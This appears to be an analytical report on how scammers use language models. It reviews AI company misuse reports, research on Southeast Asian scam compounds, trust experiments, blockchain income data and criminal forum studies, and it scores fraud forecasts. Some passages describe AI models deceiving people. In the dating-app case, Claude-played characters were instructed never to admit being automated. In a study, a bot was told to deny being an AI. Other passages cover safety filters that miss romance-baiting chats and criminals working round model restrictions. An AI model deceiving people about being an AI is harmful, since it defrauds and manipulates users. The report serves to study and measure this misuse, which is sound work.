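OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes a Cambodian investment scam that began with bulk text messages to American phones. One message reached an OpenAI investigator. The texts invited people to join WhatsApp groups named after what looked like a legitimate investment firm. A newcomer would see about six people discussing investments, one posing as an expert and the others as investors with varying degrees of confidence. The scammers had written the whole conversation in Chinese and used ChatGPT to translate it all at once. Eventually the "expert" would suggest that the newcomer invest too.

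When WhatsApp banned the groups, the gang used ChatGPT to write messages blaming a competitor for false reports. OpenAI does not report how many victims this scam had or how much they lost.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), the latest report on a fraud case, describes a network in or near Poipet, a Cambodian city known for scam compounds. The network ran investment, romance, gambling and fake police scams at the same time. Workers used ChatGPT to translate chats, forge passports and legal notices, and keep records of employees' debts and fines. Some of their conversations referred to detention and escape attempts. OpenAI says the network may have interacted with hundreds of targets. Users mentioned individual victims losing thousands of dollars, but OpenAI says the total is unknown.

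TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* presented this as evidence that "hundreds" of victims lost thousands. The difference in total losses could be large. A gang that chats with 400 people takes $15,000 if five of them lose $3,000 each, but $1.2 million if all 400 lose that much.

### Efficiency and new capabilities

OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that every scam operation it had banned that year "primarily used AI as a scaling and efficiency tool". Most of the scammers added AI to existing methods, and most of their requests were for simple tasks such as translation. In February 2026 OpenAI added that how a gang reached its targets, for example through paid ads, played a significant role in its success regardless of how much AI it used. It also said its evidence was too fragmentary to compare scams reliably.

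This is believable, but OpenAI did not measure efficiency. It has not published an estimate of the hours a gang saved or compared gangs that used ChatGPT with gangs that didn't.

It can also be hard to tell greater efficiency from a new capability. OpenAI (2025) found that the Cambodian network behind the June 2025 task scam wrote recruitment messages in English, Spanish, German, Swahili, Kinyarwanda and Haitian Creole. Probably nobody in the network spoke all six, so writing in all of them may have been a new capability. But free translation software covered those languages before ChatGPT came out, so the gain may have been messages that sounded less like translations.

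Efficiency alone could still lead to much more fraud. If 100 workers can each chat with 20 targets, and a model lets each handle 40, the gang can reach twice as many people without any new methods. Senior Interpol officials say in The Star's *AI helps scam centres evade crackdown in Asia, dupe more victims* (2026) that cheap AI tools let scam centres target more people faster. But a gang short of money mules or good advertising might keep the same number of targets and employ 50 workers instead of 100.

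OpenAI's finding therefore counts only against a forecast that AI would soon produce new types of scam. It is consistent with forecasts that AI would make fraud cheaper. In 2018 Brundage and colleagues suggested that attackers might no longer need to speak their targets' language, and these gangs most often asked for translation.

### "Up to three times more often"

OpenAI also reported in October 2025 that people use ChatGPT to identify and avoid scams millions of times a month. It estimated that people do this "up to three times more often" than they use it for scams.

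OpenAI did not say whether a "use" was a message, a conversation or a person, and the ratio could be quite different for each. It also did not give the period, describe how it recognised either kind of use, or explain whether "up to" referred to the top of a range or the best month. It did not say whether it had allowed for scammers it failed to detect. If it left them out, the true ratio is lower than the published one, and the published ratio would rise if scammers got better at hiding.

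The estimate implies that people use ChatGPT for scams at least about 670,000 times a month, if "millions" means at least two million checks a month and there are at most three checks for each use in a scam. This assumes that OpenAI counted checks and scam uses in the same way. One busy gang could account for thousands of those uses, but the problem is still larger than a few case studies suggest.

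Even an exact ratio of protective to harmful uses would not measure harm. Suppose three people ask ChatGPT about suspicious texts, and one of them would otherwise have lost $600. A scammer has ChatGPT write a text and sends it to 50,000 phones, and five recipients lose $1,000 each. Protective uses outnumber harmful ones three to one, but they save $600 and the scam costs its victims $5,000. If the scammer had only asked for a translation of "good morning", the harm might have been close to nothing. In either case, the scammer might have managed without ChatGPT, and the people who asked about suspicious texts might have ignored them anyway.

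The estimate shows that fraud reports alone give a one-sided picture of AI's effect. OpenAI found people using ChatGPT to recognise each scam in its October report. Nobody has yet measured how much money these checks save.

### Anthropic's dating apps

Anthropic has described more automation than OpenAI has. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) wrote of an "end-to-end fraud supply chain", based on four cases. One criminal used Claude, Anthropic's model, to build profiles of victims from stolen computer data, another to run a shop for stolen credit cards, and a third to set up a service selling fake identities. The fourth case was a Telegram bot that wrote messages for romance scammers and had more than 10,000 monthly users. The phrase "end-to-end" could mislead, because Anthropic described separate operators working on different parts of fraud rather than one gang using AI for every step.

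Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, describes a Chinese app studio that had built more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. About three quarters of the profiles in the feed belonged to characters played by Claude. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 of these characters talked to at least 25,000 people, and Claude produced about 2.36 million messages, or roughly 94 per person. Users, mainly in the United States, had a limited number of messages and paid for more.

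The studio hired people for what Claude couldn't do, such as live video calls, which helped convince users that everyone on the app was real. Even these workers usually chose from three replies suggested by another company's model. Claude held conversations by itself, with instructions never to admit to being automated, whereas in OpenAI's cases workers mostly pasted messages into ChatGPT and copied out the answers.

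Anthropic did not report how much users spent. The scheme made money from message fees, whereas a romance-baiting scam takes someone's savings, so 25,000 users might have lost less in total than a few dozen victims of investment fraud would. But the case is good evidence that a model can keep up thousands of deceptive relationships at once, as the 2018 report had vaguely anticipated.

Anthropic's clearest example of automated phishing was a spying operation. A Russian group built AI workflows that registered web domains, set up servers, sent phishing emails and watched for successful break-ins. The human operator stepped in mainly to adjust the instructions. A fraud gang could presumably do the same, but it would still have to get the money out.

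### Google's hackers

Google's reports are mostly about hacking. In November 2025, a month after OpenAI's remark about efficiency, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) said that adversaries were no longer using AI "just for productivity gains", because some had deployed malware that used AI to change its behaviour while running. OpenAI's remark was about scams, a different kind of crime. Google's February 2026 edition still described "productivity gains" in social engineering, the activity it covers that is closest to the scams OpenAI described.

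The May 2026 edition of Google's report covers software flaws, malware and state-backed groups in detail but has little about fraud against the public. Its most relevant finding is that attackers asked models to map the finance and human resources departments of large companies, which Google says helps them write better-targeted phishing emails. The report gives no figures for click rates or losses.

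Google has since used stronger language. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reports Google's finding that criminals and states increasingly use AI to automate and scale their attacks. In November, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) described a shift to autonomous attacks while promoting the company's AI defence product. Neither claim is specifically about fraud, so neither contradicts OpenAI's findings about scammers.

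Google can also find AI use outside its own service, because it owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins at other companies. In May it reported on a criminal group's attack code. Google was confident that an AI model had helped write the code, but did not think the model was its own, Gemini.

### What the companies miss

OpenAI and Anthropic can report only the abuse they know about, and they have often learned of it from outsiders. WhatsApp provided the lead for the Poipet case, an independent researcher alerted Anthropic to the romance-scam bot, and the investment gang happened to text an OpenAI investigator. OODA Loop's *OpenAI helps spammers plaster 80,000 sites with messages that bypassed filters* describes AkiraBot, a spam program that used an OpenAI model for four months before the security company SentinelOne reported it. The public cases may therefore be the ones that outsiders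 could easily notice.

A company also sees only the part of a scheme that uses its own models. The dating-app studio used models from several companies, each for a different job. If OpenAI's enforcement improves and scammers switch to open-weight models, which they can run privately, OpenAI will find less fraud, though there may be just as much of it.

The companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. Its September report ran to 154 pages, according to Al-Monitor's *Weapons, spyware and AI scams* (2026), but its section on scams has only the dating-app case. Choosing cases for novelty makes criminals look more inventive than they are, because it tends to leave out routine uses, such as a gang correcting its spelling with ChatGPT, that may be far more typical.

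The companies also don't say how many similar gangs there are, so a case study of one gang can't show how much such gangs take in total. If the Klub Romantis gang really took $5,000 a day, it would make about $1.8 million a year. Ten gangs like that would be a small part of world fraud, while 5,000 would take $9 billion a year, slightly more than Americans reported losing to investment fraud in 2025.

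The companies also have an interest in showing that their enforcement works. They typically end a case report with the accounts they banned and the information they shared with partners, and rarely say whether the gang went out of business. But they also publish unflattering details. Anthropic admits that Claude stayed in character in nearly all the dating-app conversations it sampled, including some in which users disclosed serious illness. The individual case reports are therefore probably honest. The companies' omissions, especially of totals, are a bigger problem.

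### Making the reports count

An AI company could start by publishing how many fraud networks it bans each year, using a consistent definition, and how many users it has. Without the user count, a rise in bans would be as hard to interpret as SlashNext's rise in detections.

An AI company would also need to estimate how much fraud it misses. It could hire testers to run mock scams on its service without telling the enforcement team. If the team catches 20% of the mock scams and bans 1,000 real networks, there may be about 5,000 real networks in all. If the team catches 40% the next year and bans 2,000, the total probably hasn't changed, even though bans have doubled.

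Two companies could also compare lists, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by tagging some and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. If one company finds n₁ networks, another finds n₂, and m are on both lists, then

total number of networks ≈ n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

If OpenAI found 200 networks, WhatsApp found 300, and 60 were the same, the estimated total would be 1,000. This method works only if the companies find networks independently. If they shared leads and the overlap rose to 120, the estimate would fall to 500, so each company would have to leave out cases that began with a tip from the other. The estimate would also cover only networks that use both services.

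A company could show what ordinary misuse looks like by describing a random sample of its fraud cases alongside the most striking ones. Banks or police could check some of the sample against payment records, so the company wouldn't have to rely on scammers' boasts about their earnings. Publishing this might help criminals a little, for example by showing them which services catch the fewest scams, but releasing yearly figures after a delay would reduce that risk.

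If AI companies reported what share of the fraud networks they ban use models in a particular way, forecasters could make predictions that people could check against those figures. For example, a forecaster could predict that at least 10% of the fraud networks OpenAI bans in 2027 will have a model chatting with victims without a worker approving each message. OpenAI has described one network that worked partly in this way, but has not said what share of the fraud networks it bans do so.

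## Romance and investment scams run by chat

Most of the forecasts were about email. Yet victims who report to the FBI lose nearly three times as much to investment fraud as to business email compromise (BEC), and investment fraud often depends on weeks of chat. The 2018 report by Brundage and colleagues mentioned chatbots that win people's trust in longer conversations, but only in one sentence.

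The most detailed evidence on AI in these scams comes from Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. Between 2022 and 2025 they interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations in Southeast Asia. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly survivors of human trafficking, and 30 had more senior or specialised jobs, such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist.

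### From a wrong number to a fake investment

Gressel and colleagues divide a romance-baiting investment scam into three stages, which they call hook, line and sinker.

Workers make the first contact, called the hook, by texting strangers as if by mistake or approaching them from fake dating and social media profiles. In the first few conversations, workers have to find out the person's age, job, city, family background, daily schedule and investment experience. The team then drops anyone who seems poor, sceptical or slow to reply. Workers move the promising targets to an encrypted app, where the dating site can no longer detect the scam.

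The "line" stage builds trust over weeks or months. The worker messages the victim every day, following a playbook. One survivor had posed as a successful woman in her 30s who worked in the beauty industry, because most men wouldn't ask many questions about it. The worker brings up investment gradually. When one victim kept refusing to invest, the scammer praised this caution, then asked the victim to help manage the scammer's own account instead and talked about their future together.

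In the last stage, the sinker, senior staff take over and bring the target onto a fake trading platform. One trafficking victim had heard that a gang could buy a copy of such a website for a little over $200. To make the platform look genuine, the gang often lets the target withdraw a small amount before it starts inventing fees.

Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) describes a widower, Simon, who lost $800,000 in a few months to someone he knew as Emily. He still had to repay $185,000 he had borrowed. Reporters later found Emily's fake profile and hundreds of pages of her chats with Simon in files leaked from a compound in Myanmar.

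### Who types the messages

At least 300,000 people work in scam operations across Southeast Asia, according to estimates in a United Nations human rights report (summarised in Global Issues, *UN report exposes torture, rape in Southeast Asia's multi-billion-dollar scam centres*, 2026). Recruiters lured many of them abroad with offers of ordinary jobs, and gangs then detained and beat them.

Gressel and colleagues mapped one division of about 300 people in Myanmar. About 260 of them (87%) did the hook and line work, and the other 40 or so handled the sinker, management, money laundering and technology. In the abstract, they describe this as 87% of "scam labor", but the figure comes from one division, and other gangs may split the work differently.

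The figure also measures staff, not money. If a model took over all the hook and line work, the gang could steal the same amount with 40 people. To steal more, it would need to get more victims through the final stage, the sinker. Even if the gang could retrain all 260 chat workers for the jobs the other 40 do, it could handle at most about seven and a half times as many victims, and in practice far fewer, because gangs trust only their most skilled people with the sinker.

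### AI inside the compounds

From late 2024, Gressel and colleagues also asked interviewees about AI, and all 34 said that workers used ChatGPT every day. As in OpenAI's cases, workers used it mainly to polish drafts, translate messages and suggest replies. Managers told them to avoid Chinese models, for fear of government surveillance.

Fewer than 35% of the 34 insiders described more ambitious trials, such as having a model draft replies to several victims at once for one worker to manage. None reported a gang fully automating the line stage. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than a model.

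*Four days to make victims fall in love*, an Associated Press investigation (Kinetz, 2026), found heavier use of AI. It describes Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man trafficked to a scam centre in Myanmar. Using software built with American AI models, he chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift and had four days to make each one fall in love. His records show about 50,000 targets in a month. Chatting with 100 people at a time for four days each would cover only about 750 people a month, so the great majority of the 50,000 probably received little more than an opening message.

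DVB's *How global scammers in Myanmar use US tech to fleece people* (2026), from the same investigation, identifies the models as mainly ChatGPT and Gemini. The software also lets managers monitor their workers, and The Journal's *Takeaways from AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused* adds that it generates automated replies. Supervisors with electric batons still patrolled the desks. In Koorimannil's case, at least, the gang used AI to make coerced workers more productive and had not replaced them.

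*UN Report Details Southeast Asia’s Interconnected Criminal Economy* (Koroleva, 2026) says the UN drugs and crime office documented criminals' use of generative AI, deepfakes and automated fraud. UN News (2026) mentions deepfakes and voice cloning. These broad descriptions don't show how much of the chatting AI does, because a gang can use a deepfake for one short video call while people type every message.

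The drugs and crime office also found job advertisements aimed at speakers of German, Polish, Dutch and several other European languages. Gangs would have less reason to recruit these speakers if ChatGPT had made language skills unnecessary, although they may want native speakers for phone calls.

### A week with two strangers

Gressel and colleagues tested whether a model could build trust without a worker's help. They told volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer texted two partners on WhatsApp for a week, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One partner was a person, and the other was a program that wrote its messages with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025.

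The program split its messages into short bursts, added typos, waited before answering and went offline at night. The researchers instructed it to deny being an AI. Both partners followed a seven-day plan based on scam playbooks but kept the conversation platonic. On the last day, each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

Thirty-two people enrolled, and 22 finished. The trust scores below come from the WIRED article *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (Greenberg, 2026).

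| | AI partner | Human partner |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust score, from 1 to 5 | 3.78 | 3.31 |
| Volunteers who installed the app | 46% (about 10 people) | 18% (about 4 people) |
| Share of volunteers' messages | 70–80% | 20–30% |

If the volunteers trusted both partners equally, a gap in trust scores this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The result for the app is less certain because it depends on how many people installed both apps. A difference at least this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, and about 18% of the time if none of them did.

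Only one of the 22 volunteers worked out unprompted that a partner was an AI. Even with so few volunteers, this result makes it unlikely that much more than a quarter of similar people would notice within a week. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly named which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, but people may also notice the signs and not think of a chatbot until someone suggests it. If so, a simple warning could protect them.

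### What a harmless request can show

The AI's human competitors were fairly weak. Gressel and colleagues write that they recruited them from a university and gave them six hours of training, though Greenberg describes the human partner as an expert in romance scams. The researchers acknowledge that real scammers have months of practice and may face violence if they fail. The human partners also chatted as part of their working day, so the AI may have won some of its trust by being available more often, which would still be useful to a gang.

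The requests also differed, with the human recommending a puzzle game and the AI asking for a review of a productivity app. The AI had said two days earlier that it was helping a friend improve this app, so volunteers may have felt they were doing a new friend a favour. The researchers used different apps to avoid suspicion, but they could have swapped the two requests for half of the volunteers.

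Both partners had introduced themselves as part of the study team, which probably made any download seem safer. The volunteers had agreed to keep chatting for a week, whereas a real target can stop replying after the first message. The app was also free. The 46% figure is therefore weak evidence of how many people would send a stranger $5,000.

### Friendly messages look harmless

AI companies may find it hard to stop models from being used for the line stage, because a question about how someone's day went is suspicious only if you know what the scammer plans to do later. Gressel and colleagues generated conversations for several kinds of scam and ran them through commercial filters. Llama Guard 3, Meta's filter, flagged 97.6% of the tax scams, which contained threats and urgent demands. It flagged 2% of the romance-baiting conversations, in each case by mistaking a harmless message for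 a harmful one.

Anthropic told Greenberg that the study did not reflect its current safeguards, and that its newer model, Claude Opus 5, had responded appropriately in 97% of simulated romance-scam conversations. The researchers replied that this figure probably covered whole scams, including the request for money. A gang could avoid that test by using a model for the friendly chat and a person for the investment pitch. In the researchers' recent tests, Claude Opus 5 admitted to being an AI when told that deceiving people was unethical, but never when simply asked.

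### Do gangs that buy AI earn more?

Many of these scams take payment in cryptocurrency, and most cryptocurrencies record every transfer on a public ledger called a blockchain. The analysis company Chainalysis used these records to compare scams whose operators had paid known sellers of AI tools with other scams. *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (2026) presented the results to a US Senate committee.

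| | Paid an AI seller | No visible payment to one |
|---|---|---|
| Average income per scam | $3.2 million | $719,000 |
| Median income per day | $4,838 | $518 |
| Average incoming transfers per day | 35.1 | 3.89 |

Burns Koven takes the extra transfers as a sign that AI lets scammers manage more victims at once. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* goes further and describes the gap as "the same operation reaching more people and converting more of them". But Chainalysis compared different operations, and the ones that bought AI may have been larger to begin with.

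In an invented example, AI tools are useless, 10 large gangs make $6 million each, and 90 small ones make $300,000 each. Half of the large gangs buy AI tools, because they have money to spend and staff to try things out, but only five of the small ones do. The buyers then average $3.15 million and the others about $617,000. This gap is bigger than the one Chainalysis found, even though it exists only because large gangs are more likely to buy the tools.

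Large gangs are also easier to identify as AI buyers because they make more payments of every kind, which gives Chainalysis more chances to spot one that went to an AI seller. Chainalysis cannot see purchases that gangs make by bank card, so some gangs that use AI are counted in the comparison group. If AI does help, this misclassification makes the gap look smaller than it is.

Other figures in the testimony suggest that the size of the operation explains much of the difference. Scams that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times more effective in dollar terms than ordinary scams, and those using phishing kits were 688 times more effective. Buying accounts could not plausibly multiply a small gang's income by 238. The comparison also counts face-swapping and deepfake software as "AI", along with language models, so even a real effect might have little to do with chat.

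A fairer test would follow each gang's income before and after it first bought AI, and compare it with the income of gangs that had been the same size and growing at the same rate but had bought none.

### Cheap labour or a coming uplift

Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, told Greenberg that gangs may not yet feel forced to automate fully, because trafficked workers cost almost nothing and some also bring in a ransom. The gangs are still building compounds for these workers. According to DVB, satellite images show at least 25 new ones in Myanmar since a crackdown in late 2025.

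The opposing view is that AI will help criminals most with chat, since chat takes up most of their labour and a model did well at it in the experiment. Both views could be right if cheap labour is only delaying AI's effect. But cheap labour is a weak explanation for the delay if models are already much better at winning trust, as another invented example shows.

Suppose a gang pays a worker $15 a day to chat with 100 people, or 15 cents per person, and a model would cost 30 cents per person. Over a 30-day chat, the model costs an extra $4.50 per target. If one target in 500 loses $10,000, the gang makes an average of $20 per target. A model that raised the rate to one in 400 would bring in $25, which covers its extra cost. If it raised the rate as much as the AI raised compliance in the experiment, it would bring in about $51. A gang that knew this would switch to the model immediately, however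 little it paid its workers.

So either the gangs haven't realised how good models are, models are not much better than experienced scammers, or something later in the scam limits what the gangs can steal. That limit could be a shortage of senior staff for the final stage or trouble laundering the money.

Researchers could check how automated these scams are by tracking when scammers work. Burns Koven reports that payments to romance-baiting scams drop during the week-long Chinese New Year holiday, which suggests that people still run them. But payments could drop even if models did all the chatting, because senior staff would be away. The timing of messages would be better evidence. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that chats with scammers while posing as a victim. If such a system kept getting personal replies through the holiday, or during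 a police raid on the compound, a model would probably be writing them.

Measuring the uplift would require records of who paid. Police who seize a compound's computers could compare how often similar targets of the same gang paid when handled by workers and when handled by a model. If the two groups paid equally often, AI would mainly be saving labour, and losses would not necessarily rise as gangs adopt it. If the model's targets paid twice as often, and the gang's total income also rose, the forecasters would have been right to expect a large effect from AI, though most of them were writing about email.

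## How each forecast scores and why the errors arose

Five of the forecasts and claims are old enough to score, at least provisionally. SlashNext's 1,265% figure was a claim about the previous year, not a prediction, but it can be wrong in the same ways.

| | Direction | Timing | Size | Mechanism | Cause | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on GPT-2, 2019 | Right | Later than OpenAI expected | None given | Partly right | Not shown | Models did come to write spam, but they were much better models, years later |
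| SlashNext, 2023 | Unclear | Unclear | Far too high | Partly right | Very doubtful | APWG counted fewer phishing sites over the same months |
| NCSC, 2024 | Depends on the source | Depends on the source | None given | Probably right | Not shown | One British survey found less phishing and another found more fraud |
| Deloitte, 2024 | Right | Due in 2027 | Total plausible, email far too high | Wrong on email | Not shown | Investment fraud grew quickly and email fraud hardly grew |
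| Hoxhunt, 2025 | Right | Right for templates, early for agents | No threshold given | Partly right | Not shown | Kits spread AI-made emails, but few were written for one researched person |

Predicting that fraud losses would rise was easy, because reported losses were already climbing before ChatGPT was released. No forecast scores well on AI's role in that rise, because no source compares losses with AI to losses without it.

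Vague forecasts also have an advantage in the table. SlashNext and Deloitte both gave figures for email attacks that look far too high, while OpenAI and the NCSC gave none and so couldn't get the size wrong. Deloitte's forecast was still more useful to a bank than one without figures, because the bank could check it against the FBI's data every April and change its plans.

### One judgement, two Brier scores

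The NCSC wrote that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume of cyber attacks over two years, which means a probability of at least 95% on PHIA's scale. A judge could treat this as a 95% forecast and count it as true if attacks rose at all, whatever the reason.

The forecast fails if the judge uses the government's survey of businesses, in which the share reporting phishing fell from 42% to 38%. Its Brier score is then (0.95 − 0)² = 0.9025, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. If the judge instead uses the Crime Survey for England and Wales, the forecast comes true, because estimated frauds rose from 3.2 million to 4.5 million, and the score is (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025.

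A judge who can't decide between the two surveys could estimate the probability, q, that attacks really increased. The NCSC's expected score is then 0.0025 × q + 0.9025 × (1 − q). This is better than 0.25, the score for answering "50%" to everything, only if q is above 72.5%.

The choice of survey matters this much because the forecast was so confident. A forecast of 55% would have scored 0.2025 or 0.3025, depending on the survey, and few people would argue over the difference. An agency that wants to say "almost certainly" therefore has the most reason to name its data source in advance, because otherwise its supporters and critics can each pick a survey afterwards.

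### Why better text need not raise profit

After their Starbucks experiment in 2023, Heiding and colleagues thought "more and better phishing attacks" were likely in the near future, because models made good phishing emails easier to produce. Most of the forecasts are likewise inferences from what a tool can do to what criminals will do with it. These inferences can fail because criminals need to make a profit, and better text doesn't always help them do that.

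In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) explains why a more believable email can lose scammers money. In an online collection of emails promising a share of a hidden fortune, 51% placed the money in Nigeria and another 34% elsewhere in West Africa, although many people already associated Nigeria with scams. Herley argues that sending the email costs almost nothing, but every reply starts a long correspondence that takes up the scammer's time. An absurd story puts off people who would have become suspicious later, so those who still reply are the most likely to pay.

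In Herley's model, the scammer's expected return is

return = (d × t × G − (1 − d) × f × C) × N

N is the number of potential targets, and d is the share of them who would eventually pay. The scammer corresponds with a share t of those payers and a share f of everyone else. G is the net gain from a payer, and C is the cost of corresponding with someone who doesn't pay.

In the invented example below, each payer sends $1,000. A correspondence costs $50 if a person writes it and $1 if a language model does.

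| | Payers who reply | Others who reply | Return at $50 each | Return at $1 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absurd email | 10 | 90 | $5,000 | $9,900 |
| Convincing email | 15 | 985 | −$35,000 | $14,000 |

The convincing email produces more victims, but the scammer spends $50 on each of the 985 people who never pay, which is far more in total than the 15 payers bring in. A model that only improves the first email would make this scammer poorer. If the model also handles the correspondence, the convincing email becomes the better choice. Herley's argument therefore counts against forecasts based on better-written lures and gives some support to those based on cheap correspondence.

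Herley did not test the explanation against data on who pays. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* points out that the absurd emails may come from beginners who copy an old format and rarely succeed. The arithmetic is correct either way, but it may not describe what successful scammers do.

Florêncio and Herley make a related argument in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). An attacker who targets many people has to make a profit on average, so many attacks that would work on a particular person are not worth trying on everyone. An attacker who knows the name of someone's dog may occasionally get into that person's bank account, but finding out a million dogs' names would cost far more than the accounts they opened would be worth.

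Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, classed spear phishing as an attack that doesn't scale, since someone has to research each target. Language models weaken this argument by making the research cheap. Czybik and colleagues have since automated it, along with the writing, for three cents a person, or $30,000 for a million targets. If each account yields $5,000, the criminal needs to empty six of them to break even, though getting the money out of the bank is difficult.

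The AI share is also highest in spam, which makes little money. Herley cites one estimate that all the world's spammers earned tens of millions of dollars a year, and another that a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) sending a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners $2.7 million. These figures are old, but if spam still earned that much and AI had doubled that income, the increase would be less than 1% of the $20.9 billion in losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2025.

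### When moving the money sets the limit

Suppose a gang steals 500 working bank passwords a month and recruits 20 money mules. Herley writes that a gang can use a mule only once or twice before the transfers start to bounce, so assume each mule passes on one transfer of $5,000. The gang's monthly takings are then

the smaller of 500 passwords and 20 mules × $5,000 = $100,000

The gang spends $2,000 on writing emails, $8,000 on sending them and running fake websites, and $20,000 on recruiting mules, who keep a 10% commission. All these figures are invented.

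| | Passwords | Mules | Money stolen | Costs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 500 | 20 | $100,000 | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| A model writes the emails for nothing | 500 | 20 | $100,000 | $38,000 | $62,000 |
| Its emails also collect twice as many passwords | 1,000 | 20 | $100,000 | $38,000 | $62,000 |
| It writes the emails and helps recruit 10 more mules | 500 | 30 | $150,000 | $43,000 | $107,000 |

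Cutting the cost of writing to zero raises the gang's profit by about 3% but doesn't increase the amount it steals from victims. Doubling the number of stolen passwords doesn't help the gang, because it was already leaving 480 of the original 500 unused. Someone who measured only clicks or stolen passwords would therefore report that AI had made the gang twice as effective.

The last row shows that language models could still matter a great deal. If a model writes fake job advertisements that recruit 50% more mules, the gang steals 50% more money. A forecaster therefore needs to know which step limits how much the gang can steal and whether a model helps with that step.

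This example fits stolen bank passwords best. For a romance-baiting gang, the limit may instead be how many skilled staff it has for the final stage, or how many lonely people have savings.

### What criminals say on their forums

Criminals discuss their tools on forums, so the forums provide evidence that victims and AI companies don't have. In the broadest study of these forums, *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), Hughes, Collier and Thomas searched an archive of more than 100 million posts for AI-related terms. They found 97,895 discussions begun between November 2022 and December 2025, and closely read about 3,200 of them.

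Researchers found plenty of excitement about AI but little disruption. People were making money from it mainly in low-profit schemes that already relied on automation, such as filling websites with text to earn advertising revenue, selling hastily made e-books, running social media bots and some kinds of romance scam. Beginners gained little from AI coding help, partly because ready-made criminal scripts were easy to get. Chatbots sold for crime, such as WormGPT, attracted many requests for free access but few reports of success. The apparent developers of one admitted that it did nothing an unrestricted ChatGPT couldn't do.

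Some romance scammers complained that AI hurt their business. They said lonely people were talking to chatbots instead of to them, and others had become wary of anyone who might be a bot.

Hughes and colleagues later extended the search to July 2026. From January, many forum users began using Anthropic's Claude for ordinary programming, as legitimate developers were doing. A typical user announced a finished AI-assisted project and then complained that it wasn't making any money. Programming was another step that AI had made easier but that was not the main obstacle.

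In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) examined how criminals' discussion of AI varies across the stages of a fraud. They collected 373,024 posts and comments from February 2018 to January 2026 in nine communities on Dread, a large darknet forum. They grouped the communities by stage, from hacking skills and stolen card data to attacks on banks and money laundering, and searched for 32 AI-related terms.

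Mentions of AI rose about twentyfold after ChatGPT's release, but they made up only 0.30% of everything posted over the eight years. The hacking community accounted for 62% of the mentions. The banking and laundering communities had eight between them, compared with about 52 expected at the forum's average rate. The first mention in the laundering community came 27 months after ChatGPT's release.

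This fits the idea that AI helps least with moving the money. Laundering posts also drew more replies than posts about any other stage, perhaps because laundering is hard and every case is different, though people in small communities may just reply to each other more. Sundriyal and colleagues write that AI "saturates" the communities that share knowledge. That is too strong, because even in the hacking community only about 1% of posts and comments mention AI.

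A lack of forum posts about AI is weak evidence that criminals aren't using it, because nobody needs to announce that they translated a message with ChatGPT. Insiders interviewed by Gressel and colleagues said scam workers used it every day, and those workers are unlikely to post on Dread. Hughes and colleagues could not see closed groups, but they argue that a really profitable method would have produced a visible trade in tools and guides. That argument is persuasive for specialised software, but less so for a chatbot that anyone can open in a browser.

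### Delayed, prevented, missed or overstated

The large losses that some forecasters expected from AI-written fraud have not clearly appeared. Four explanations are plausible, and different ones may be right for different crimes.

The harm may come later than forecast, as Clark thinks it did with OpenAI's warnings. Delay is most believable for automated spear phishing and chat scams, where models have done well in tests and gangs have only begun to automate. It is less believable for ordinary phishing emails, because models have written those well since GPT-4 and spammers now use the models widely. Anyone who relies on this explanation should say how long to wait, because otherwise no result could count against it.

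Safeguards may have prevented some fraud. Hughes and colleagues found that from late 2024 forum users struggled to get around the restrictions on mainstream models, and that their workarounds usually stopped working within days. Many turned to models they could run themselves, which were slower and less capable. But safeguards do little against romance baiting, because the messages look harmless.

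For email fraud, a more likely explanation for the forecast errors is defences outside the models, such as phone calls to confirm new bank details. APWG reported a jump in attempted wire-transfer fraud. If the FBI's figures for 2026 show no matching rise in losses, that will be evidence for this explanation.

The statistics may have missed the harm, quite possibly for investment fraud, because the FBI can't tell how much of it involves AI. This is less likely for business email compromise (BEC), where total reported losses have grown slowly. A large rise in actual losses would have gone unrecorded only if victims had started reporting a much smaller share of them just as AI arrived. Nothing suggests that they did, and complaints to the FBI have become more common.

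Overstatement is the best remaining explanation for SlashNext's claim and for Deloitte's figure for email fraud. It is unclear whether AI's effect on chat scams was also overstated, because nobody has yet separated that effect from the growth of an industry that was already thriving.

### Who gains from a forecast

Security vendors sell protection, so they profit from alarm. Hughes and colleagues warn that the press and vendors have "clear incentives" to present small experiments as a major phenomenon when reporting on AI crime. Such exaggeration predates language models. Herley complained in *Everything You Know About Password-Stealing Is Wrong* of trillion-dollar estimates and press stories about easy billions in cybercrime, at a time when stealing passwords was "a terrible business opportunity".

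AI developers have mixed incentives. A warning can advertise how powerful a model is, as critics said of GPT-2, while a report on banned accounts can make the company look in control of the problem. OpenAI's statement that scammers mainly use its models for efficiency also helps it avoid blame for new kinds of crime, but Hughes and colleagues independently reached much the same conclusion from criminals' own discussions.

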